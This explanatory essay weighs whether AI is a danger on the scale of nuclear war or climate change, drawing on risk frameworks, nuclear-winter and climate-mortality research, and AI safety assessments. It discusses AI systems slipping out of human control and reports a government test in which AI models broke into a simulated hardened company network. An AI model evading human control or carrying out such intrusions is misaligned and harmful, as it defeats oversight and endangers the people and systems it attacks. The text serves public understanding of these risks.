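# Is today's AI a danger on the scale of nuclear war or climate change, and how can the risk of technologies not yet invented be judged?

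## What is being compared, and what would make two threats comparable?

Scientists, company heads and campaigners often rank artificial intelligence (AI) with nuclear war, and sometimes with climate change, among the threats to civilisation. The best-known example is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such ...".

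More than 300 people signed it on the day, Fortune (2023) reported. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists who laid the foundations of today's AI, and the heads of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Some signatories had worked on the older threats, including Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, the climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

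The sentence commits these people to less than many readers assume. The word "other" places extinction by AI in the class of societal-scale risks, and "priority" expresses a judgement about where effort should go. The sentence contains no claim about whether AI is as likely as nuclear war to kill people, how many it might kill, how or when. The comparison is also uneven, because it sets one outcome of AI, the death of everyone, beside two kinds of event that could each deserve priority even if neither could kill everyone. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger claim, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

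In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities distinguished three readings of "alongside": AI matters just as much as the other two risks, it is in roughly the same class, or it belongs somewhere in the general portfolio of risks. In the organisation's first survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked a new sample for reasons, 36% of those who disagreed said that other priorities mattered more. Many of them were rejecting the first reading, which the statement does not require.

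Climate change, which these dissenters often brought up, is missing from the sentence. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, pointed out the omission on the day of publication and added that catastrophic climate change "has very likely already begun". CAIS gave no reason for the omission in its press release. Commenters under the forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* guessed that climate was left out because an AI disaster might be abrupt while warming is gradual, and because mentioning climate would have drawn attacks from both political sides in the United States. McKibben signed anyway. He told a reporter, in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time.

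The examples follow the words "such as", so the omission does not imply that climate change falls outside the class. Other lists include different threats. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* groups nuclear war, pandemics, rapid and severe climate change and advanced AI together. The Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) describes a report on global catastrophic risks that includes climate change among its five threats, but AI only as a tool in military decision-making.

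### Two claims about AI

The comparison involves two claims. The first is that present-day AI is already a threat on the scale of nuclear war or climate change, and the second is that AI may become one. Present-day AI here means the systems that developers had built and tested by December 2026, released or not. Researchers can at least partly check the first claim by testing these systems, but the second is a forecast that no test of an existing system can settle.

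CAIS made the second claim. Its press release is about "advanced, future AI systems", and in it the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the kind of conversation that nuclear scientists were having before anyone had built an atomic bomb. Those scientists were right to discuss the weapon before it threatened anybody.

Lazar and colleagues pressed the signatories on this distinction. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the company heads among them should shut their data centres at once. The three critics supposed that most signatories instead thought runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. The challenge counts against anyone who makes the first claim and keeps building these systems. Against the second claim, it shows only that more urgent problems may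 deserve to come first, which does not refute the forecast.

A person can therefore deny the first claim and hold the second, and in 2026 some of the most careful assessments took a position close to that. They focused largely on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that evidence of the abilities that could undermine control is growing, but that current abilities are insufficient for a loss of control. It bases this on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, so the two are not independent. The reviewers were more reserved about the second claim because they found too little evidence to determine reliably whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control.

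The loudest warnings that year were also about future AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He was backed by Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend). Hubinger's concern was that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was joining OpenAI's board, expects a permanent loss of control "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment".

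For Christiano, the gap between the claim about today's AI and the claim about future AI has shrunk. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If he is right, it could be correct to say that today's AI is not a danger on the scale of nuclear war or climate change, but that could stop being true within a few model releases.

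The opposite mistake is to think that denying the first claim refutes the second. Among the Americans who rejected the CAIS sentence, 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet, and Rethink Priorities noted that many of them thought this was reason enough not to worry now. That conclusion also requires, at a minimum, that AI will not become dangerous soon and that people could respond quickly enough once it did. Both may be true, but neither follows from what a system can do today.

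### Catastrophe, extinction and existential risk

The meaning of "doom" also varies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) observed that it can be literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. News reports routinely set Hinton's estimate beside Amodei's, although Hinton's was for human extinction and Amodei's was for the chance that things go "really, really badly". Readers can compare such estimates only if they know which outcome each one refers to. Three terms distinguish these outcomes.

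A global catastrophe is harm on a world scale. Writers set the threshold differently, so any figure for it has to come with the threshold its author used. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. The Second World War killed many times that number of people without bringing humanity close to extinction.

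Extinction risk is the probability that every human dies from a given cause within a stated period. The number is meaningless without the period, since a 1% chance per decade is roughly ten times the risk of a 1% chance per century.

Existential risk covers more than extinction. The philosopher Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People could survive an existential catastrophe, for instance under a tyranny that never ends or in a world that can never rebuild, and these outcomes count because the damage is permanent. Bostrom separated "terminal" harms from "endurable" ones, which humanity can recover from or learn to cope with. He placed moderate global warming and a conventional world war among the endurable, but added that being endurable does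 not make a disaster acceptable. He also judged that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential, while an all-out war between the superpowers might be. So "nuclear war" and "climate change" each cover events on both sides of his line, and a comparison with AI has to specify which nuclear war and how much warming.

Human extinction is always an existential catastrophe, and every existential catastrophe is a global one, but the reverse is not true. So for the same cause and period, the probability of extinction cannot exceed that of existential catastrophe. The abbreviation "x-risk" is also used inconsistently. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) uses it only for extinction by AI, while *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses it for any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive.

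### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Risk analysts in many fields break a risk into three parts. In the version that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply to AI, the formula is

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability.

The hazard is the source of danger, the exposure is the people or things within its reach, and the vulnerability is how badly the hazard damages them. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that the multiplication sign only means that the parts interact. Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020) use the same three parts in *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, their guidance for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. They stress that all three can change over time, partly through human decisions.

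Risk can be calculated as a number if the hazard term is a yearly probability. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious leak in any year, 2,000 people live within reach of the gas, and 5 in 100 people who breathe it die. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 2,000 × 0.05 = 1 a year. Moving the plant so that only 200 people live nearby would lower this to 0.1. Leaving the plant where it is and giving residents masks that cut the death rate to 1 in 100 would lower it to 0.2.

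Suppose a second danger has a one-in-a-million chance each year of happening, reaches a million people and kills all of them. The expected number of deaths is again 1 a year. But the leak kills about 100 people when it happens, while the second danger kills a million. A single number for risk leaves out that difference, which is most of what people argue about when they compare AI with nuclear war.

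Hendrycks and Mazeika extend the formula by dividing by the ability to cope. They suggest that if people lose control of a powerful AI system, that ability may be zero, which makes the risk infinite. This vividly conveys permanence, but it makes the formula useless for ranking threats, because any danger with no recovery comes out as infinite, however improbable it is. A comparison of threats therefore needs separate entries for probability and reversibility.

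With AI, it is also unclear what to count as the hazard. The researcher Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that in many scenarios the direct hazard is an engineered virus or a nuclear arsenal, and AI only makes its creation or use more likely. Something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely but is not itself the catastrophe is an existential risk factor, a term that *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. War between great powers is the usual example. Deaths from a virus that someone designed with AI could be counted under pandemics or under AI, and an analyst who includes them under both counts them twice. Benthall also notes that Hinton fears an AI that comes to dominate humanity on its own account, and in that scenario the AI system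 would be the hazard.

### Six respects of comparison

Since one number hides so much, a comparison of AI with nuclear war and climate change has to run along several lines. Six matter most:

1. Probability: how likely is the event within a stated period?
2. Worst-case harm: how many people could it kill or ruin?
3. Mechanism: can anyone trace the steps from cause to harm?
4. Observed harm: has the event, or a smaller version of it, ever happened?
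5. Speed: how long does the harm take to unfold once it has begun?
6. Reversibility: could people stop it midway, or recover afterwards?

Analysts of different dangers already use most of these. Bostrom measured a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Reisinger and colleagues tell climate scientists to describe a harm's magnitude and reversibility, and how well they understand its potential to occur. The features of systemic risk that Chin takes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI include high velocity and difficulty of reversal.

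An unlikely threat can carry as much expected harm as a likelier one if its worst case is bad enough. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, because the world has more than eight billion people. The arithmetic is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. But people who accept it still disagree, because of their values, about whether a small chance that everyone dies should count the same as eight million certain deaths.

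Knowing how a threat would work can greatly raise or lower its estimated probability. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom counts this as a real existential risk given what people knew then, even though it turned out to be physically impossible. Chin complains that accounts of extinction by AI mostly remain vague and lack step-by-step paths from current abilities to catastrophe. This gap in knowledge does not by itself make the danger larger or smaller.

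A record of past harm also makes a risk easier to estimate. Bostrom notes that scientists can use impacts by small meteors to estimate the chance of a species-destroying one, but most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. People also can't build a record by trial and error when humanity could not recover from the first error.

How fast a danger unfolds is easy to confuse with how soon it will begin. A danger may be decades away and then strike within an hour, or it may have begun already and take a century to cause its worst harm. AI scenarios include both fast and slow dangers. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and an accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms until society can no longer absorb a shock.

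Many disagreements over whether AI is "worse" arise because people are comparing different aspects of the threats. When Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, told Axios that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", he was comparing only probability. One dissenter in the Rethink Priorities survey focused on speed, objecting that war "can wipe us out in an instant". Another focused on observed harm, objecting that AI "is not something that is actively happening". All three could be right even if the worst outcome from AI would be more severe.

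Some entries will stay blank, but that does not mean the value is zero. In their guidance, Reisinger and colleagues ask scientists who cannot quantify a probability to describe the potential for harm in some other way that helps people decide whether to take it seriously. They also don't count every possible harm as a risk to be managed. Leaving the house can always end badly, for example, but on most days nobody would say that risk needs managing.

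## How dangerous are nuclear war and climate change, and how is that known?

Nuclear war and climate change are points of comparison for AI because scientists have studied both for decades and understand the physics well. Scientists are far less sure how many people either could kill, which depends on how governments, farmers and traders would act in conditions nobody has lived through.

### Nuclear arsenals and the end of treaty limits

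Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly count in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use. Of those, 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the usable warheads. China has around 620 and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country.

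The world total of nuclear warheads peaked above 70,000 in the 1980s and fell as the two largest nuclear powers dismantled old weapons. The number of usable warheads has started to grow again, and Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that it is about 130 higher than a year earlier. SIPRI expects the total to start rising too, because dismantlement is slowing while deployment speeds up.

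No treaty has limited the American and Russian nuclear arsenals since New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year, but without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that his administration then asked for wider talks that would include China. In June, SIPRI was still warning about the lack of a successor treaty.

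### From detonation to famine

The United States dropped the only two nuclear weapons ever used in war, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. They had killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year. A war with hundreds of weapons could kill tens or hundreds of millions of people directly. But in the worst scenarios, most deaths would come later, from hunger, many of them in countries that were not bombed.

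The cause would be nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities cools the planet and ruins harvests. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, describes the chain of events. An exploding weapon gives off a pulse of heat that can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows puts out some flames, but it also wrecks buildings and starts new fires in the rubble. If a city holds enough fuel and the weather is right, the fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards.

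The effect then depends mostly on how high the soot rises. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere, above the weather, it can stay for years. Sunlight can lift the soot higher by heating the dark particles, which warm the air around them and make it rise. The ground below receives less sunlight and cools quickly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks. The oceans cool more slowly and may stay cold for decades after the soot has gone. Cold, dark and dry growing seasons then cut harvests, exporting countries keep their food, and people in countries that depend on imports go hungry.

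A team led from Rutgers University published the best-known estimate of this famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. The team ran a climate model with six amounts of soot and used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight in models of crops and fisheries. It then worked out how many people each country could feed in the second year after the war.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year 2 |
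|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war of Russia against the United States and its allies. The final column gives the number of people who would starve if everyone else received just enough food to live on.

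In the smallest war, the world's cropland cools by about 1.5°C at worst, and crop production, counted in calories, falls by 7% over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. In the largest war, cropland cools by almost 15°C, and production is down by about 90% after three or four years. The model covers 6.7 billion people, the 2010 population of the countries studied. More than a billion of them would still have food after the largest war, so the result would be a global catastrophe by any threshold, but not extinction.

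The death counts rest on pessimistic assumptions about how people would respond. The team assumed that all international food trade would stop, that the world would eat its stored food in the first year and that farmers would not switch to hardier crops. The team also modelled a much more optimistic case, in which the world shares all its food evenly, households waste none and people eat the crops that now feed livestock. In that case, there was enough food for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The two billion deaths after a war in South Asia would therefore come largely from a failure to share food, though after the largest war there would not be enough food even with sharing.

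The wars in the table are also large. India and Pakistan together had roughly 350 warheads in 2025, fewer than the 500 in the fifth row, and the table's figure of 4,400 is more than all nine nuclear-armed states have deployed. The National Academies' committee thought countries would more likely fire about half of their warheads, and its largest scenario has 2,000. The committee added that the real number could be considerably higher or lower.

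### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

The famine deaths in the table are all calculated from the amounts of soot in the first column, the one scientists dispute. The Rutgers team took these amounts from earlier war scenarios and did not simulate the fires.

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the fires from a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. They did the work for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that earlier studies had assumed. But the vast majority stayed below about 12 km, where weather soon removed it, and no nuclear winter followed. When they placed 5 million tonnes near the top of the lower atmosphere, they got much the same cooling as the earlier studies.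 So the two sides broadly agree about what soot does once it is high up, but disagree about whether it would get there.

Alan Robock, the Rutgers climate scientist who signed the CAIS statement, and several colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel, too much wind and too short a running time, and that it left out the heat released when water vapour condenses. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), the Los Alamos group tried other fuel loads and defended its wind speed and running time. It agreed that condensation needed more research and that its simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that a firestorm was unlikely anyway in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

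Condensation greatly affects how high a firestorm's plume rises. As moist air rises and cools, its vapour turns to water and gives off heat, which drives the air higher. Tarshish and Romps (2022) calculated in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* that a dry plume would have to be at least 60°C hotter than its surroundings a kilometre or two above the ground to reach the stratosphere. Their simulated dry plumes had at most half that temperature excess, while moist ones reached the stratosphere. This weakens the Los Alamos result, but it leaves open whether a firestorm would form.

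The amount of fuel may determine whether soot from burning cities cools the climate. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, compared two cases. With 10 kg of burned material per square metre, the soot soon left the air and the global climate did not change. With 160 kg per square metre, and 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier models. Researchers have poor data on how much burnable material modern cities contain, so it is hard to say which case is closer to a real city.

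Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross adds that the laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that nuclear winter would discredit, since even a successful first strike could then starve the attacker. This interest is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions carefully, but it can't show which simulation is right. The Livermore study also only partly fits the pattern, since it did find cooling when there was enough fuel.

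Researchers have since simulated nuclear war with more climate models. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, put 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot into a Canadian model. More than two-thirds of it stayed below about 15 km and disappeared within a year. Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes raised the peak amount above 15 km from 2.0 to 5.2 million tonnes, so the harm could grow faster than the size of the war. With the smallest amount, the surface warmed slightly in the first summer before a long cooling. A British model gave a harsher result for a small war on the Ukraine-Russia border. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes average cooling in the first year of about 1°C across the Northern Hemisphere,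 about 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, with effects lasting roughly six years.

The National Academies' committee reviewed the evidence up to 2025 without running any models of its own. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate's response fairly well, but know much less about how countries would fight a nuclear war, how cities would burn and how societies would react. Each of these steps adds uncertainty, and the committee gave no death toll for any of its four scenarios. An independent panel that the United Nations set up in 2024 is due to report on the same questions in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

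Soot in the stratosphere also damages the ozone layer, so more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia over a century. That number is tiny compared with the famine estimates, but these deaths would occur in countries that took no part in the fighting.

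On this evidence, a war between Russia and the United States could plausibly kill billions of people. Whether a regional war could do so is unresolved.

### How likely is a nuclear war?

Estimates of the risk usually give a probability per year, which makes it look small. Let p be the probability of a nuclear war in any one year, so that the chance of getting through the year without one is 1 − p. If p stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance of n peaceful years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one war in n years is therefore

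1 − (1 − p)^n.

There are 74 years between the end of 2026 and the end of the century. If p, the yearly chance of nuclear war, is 1%, the chance of no nuclear war in that time is 0.99^74, or about 0.475, so the chance of at least one is about 52%. If p is ten times smaller, at 0.1%, the chance of at least one is about 7%. A difference of less than one percentage point in the yearly chance therefore greatly changes the chance by 2100.

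The historical record is only weak evidence on whether the annual probability of nuclear war is closer to 1% or 0.1%. The Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since. The chance of this would have been 46% if the annual probability had been 1% throughout, and 93% if it had been 0.1%, so the record favours the lower figure by only two to one. The record is strong evidence against much higher figures, because at 4% a year the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would have been about 4%.

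Close calls add some evidence about the risk of nuclear war. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Missile crews went on higher alert and fighter planes took off before officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles.

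On 26 September 1983, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely indicated that five American missiles were in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it odd that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and reported the warning as a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

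An analyst can estimate the probability of war from such incidents by multiplying how often serious alarms happen by the chance that one would lead to war. Suppose there is one every ten years. Then p is 1% if one alarm in ten would lead to war, and 0.1% if one in a hundred would. Historians can roughly count the known alarms, although some are surely still secret. The chance that an alarm would lead to war is mostly judgement, because every alarm so far has ended peacefully, and that could be due to luck or to safeguards that work. Petrov's superiors might have launched if he had reported an attack, or they might have waited for their ground radars, which would have shown nothing.

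Two quantitative models put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, according to *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper about what people could eat if sunlight were blocked. Such models have to rely on assumptions where historical data are missing. The yearly risk also changes with politics. SIPRI reports that in May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. *New START* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when the treaty expired, the UN warned that the risk of nuclear use was at its highest in decades.

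A nuclear war would cause nuclear winter only if it burned enough cities and the soot rose high enough, so even a reliable value of p would not be the probability of nuclear winter.

### How much warming, and how many deaths?

Climate change is already under way. The world is about 1.4°C warmer than it was in the late nineteenth century, and thermometers, satellites and ocean buoys have recorded most of the rise. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under existing policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments kept all their pledges. A year earlier, the programme had projected 3.1°C under the policies then in place, but part of the decrease came from a change of method.

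These are central estimates, and the climate could respond more strongly than they assume. The IPCC judges that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C in the long run. If the true figure is near the upper end of that range, the same emissions would do considerably more harm.

Scientists use statistics to estimate some of the deaths from warming. The *Lancet* Countdown, an international group that tracks climate and health, estimated in 2025 that heat killed about 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Some of these deaths would have happened without climate change. Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) compared actual temperatures in 43 countries with simulated ones from a world without human influence, and attributed 37% of deaths from summer heat to climate change. If that share held worldwide, warming would have caused about 200,000 heat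 deaths a year. This rough figure leaves out deaths from floods, storms and hunger, and it does not subtract the deaths from cold that warming prevents.

The World Health Organization has projected that climate change will cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) estimated 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by 4.1°C, and about 9 million if governments held warming to 2.4°C. These estimates include only deaths related to temperature, not those from war, floods or failed harvests, so the true toll could be much higher. Current policies would lead to warming between these two levels, closer to 2.4°C.

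His higher estimate is roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War, spread over eighty years. The Rutgers famine estimate for a war between Russia and the United States is more than sixty times as large, and those people would die within about two years. But the war may never happen, while some of the deaths from warming are already certain. Which danger ranks higher therefore depends heavily on whether we compare expected deaths this century or worst cases.

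### A runaway greenhouse and tipping points

People use "runaway climate change" to mean two things that differ enormously in severity and likelihood. One is a true runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away and nothing on the surface survives. The other is warming that reinforces itself for a while after passing a tipping point, a level beyond which part of the climate system changes by itself in ways that are hard to reverse.

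A warmer planet normally gives off more heat to space, which stops the warming. But a very hot, wet atmosphere becomes so opaque that the heat it gives off reaches a limit. If the planet absorbs more sunlight than this limit, it keeps heating until the oceans have evaporated. Goldblatt and colleagues (2013) calculated the limit at 282 watts per square metre. The Earth now absorbs about 240. They found that greenhouse gases could in theory trigger this runaway warming, since a steamy atmosphere would absorb more sunlight, but that human emissions are probably too small to do it. The IPCC puts the likelihood at virtually zero. The Earth also kept its oceans in the distant past, when it was much hotter and the air held far more carbon dioxide.

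Ordinary feedbacks amplify warming without running away, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that extra carbon dioxide warms the world by 1°C on its own. This puts more water vapour into the air and melts some ice, which adds a further f degrees. That extra warmth adds f × f, and so on. As long as f is less than 1, the total is

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f).

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 1.2°C without feedbacks. With them, the IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, which corresponds to a feedback factor, f, of 0.6. The feedbacks more than double the warming, but it still levels off. It would grow without limit only if f reached 1.

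Many people fear the feedback from thawing permafrost, the frozen soil of the far north, which releases greenhouse gases that cause further warming. The IPCC estimates that each degree of warming would release about 18 billion tonnes of carbon as carbon dioxide by 2100, with a range of 3 to 41 billion. The central estimate would add about 0.03°C of warming, and methane would add more. This feedback makes climate change worse and harder to stop, but it does not come close to causing runaway warming.

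Tipping points matter more for the damage they do than for the extra heat they add, and a runaway greenhouse effect is close to impossible. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) estimated that the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica could each tip at about 1.5°C of warming, with a wide margin of error. Their collapse would raise the seas by several metres or more, but it would take at least centuries, and for Greenland probably thousands of years. Coral reefs could die within decades, and many are dying now. Möller and colleagues (2024) studied the two ice sheets, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic current that warms northern Europe. They found that if the world followed current policies to 2100, there would be a 45% chance of at least one of the four tipping by 2300, even if temperatures later fell.

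Losing the low clouds that shade large areas of ocean would be far worse than most tipping points. Schneider and colleagues (2019) simulated these clouds and found that they broke up when carbon dioxide passed about 1,200 parts per million, which added roughly 8°C of warming. The level today is around 430, and current policies would not bring it near 1,200 this century, but the result suggests that very high emissions could have unexpected effects that most climate models do not include.

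### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

Kemp and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists had neglected the worst cases of climate change, and that the IPCC says much less about warming above 3°C than the likelihood and severity of such warming deserve. They defined extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and a global catastrophe as the loss of at least a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of vital systems such as food.

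"Climate Endgame" focuses mainly on harm that spreads, singling out famine, extreme weather, war and disease, each of which can make the others worse. A drought can raise food prices, which can bring down a government, and the fighting that follows can stop the next harvest. The paper projects that two billion people could live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C by 2070, up from about 30 million now, and notes that some of those places have nuclear weapons. It gives no probability of collapse or extinction, but calls for research that would make an estimate possible.

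Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied that catastrophic risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They argued that climate researchers had already spent years studying extreme futures, using emissions scenarios that the world was unlikely to follow, and that the projection of two billion people came from one of these scenarios. Kemp and colleagues answered that moderate emissions could still lead to extreme warming if the climate proved unusually sensitive.

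The critics have the better case on emissions, since projections under current policies have fallen. But this does not answer the complaint about spreading harm. A projection of 2.8°C is only just below the threshold for extreme warming in *Climate Endgame*, and neither side could show how well societies would hold together at that temperature. There is less disagreement about extinction. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who have both written books on threats to humanity's future, concluded that the direct risk from climate change appears very low. The indirect risk, for instance that climate change makes nuclear war more likely, is much harder to judge.

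### Where the evidence runs out

For both nuclear war and climate change, scientists can trace the steps from cause to physical harm and check many of them against measurements. Evidence that a darkened sky can cause famine comes from the eruptions of Laki in Iceland in 1783 and Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, which cooled distant regions and led to severe hunger. After huge forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, as the nuclear winter models predict. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot there, 250 times less than the smallest war in the Rutgers study would.

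There is no comparable evidence for the last step, from physical harm to the collapse of civilisation. Droughts may have helped to bring down some ancient societies, but those societies were regional, so people could move away or trade with neighbours whose harvests had not failed. No global civilisation has collapsed, so nobody knows how large a loss of food would cause one to collapse. Modern trade might save a country whose crops had failed, or it might spread the shortage to every importer at once.

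The Rutgers team had to choose whether to assume that trade would stop, and that choice could change its estimate by hundreds of millions of deaths. Bressler left war and famine out of his estimate because he had no reliable way to count the deaths they would cause. The National Academies' committee called it a paradox that policy is most needed where uncertainty is largest, in human behaviour. Better climate models would not remove that uncertainty for either nuclear war or climate change.

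## What harm could present-day AI systems do?

Developers and government institutes test new AI systems mainly for three risks of mass harm: attacks on computer networks, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control. Only the first two depend on a person using the system to do damage.

Most of these tests measure an ability, such as breaking into a network. A deadly attack also requires someone who wants to do the damage, gets past the developer's safeguards and reaches a target whose failure would kill people. By December 2026 testers had learned a great deal about systems' abilities but much less about these other conditions.

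### Breaking into a hardened network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced AI models can attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest.

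Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weak path planted for the models to find. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but without an account there. The testers told it only to gain administrator control of the research department's machines.

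| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

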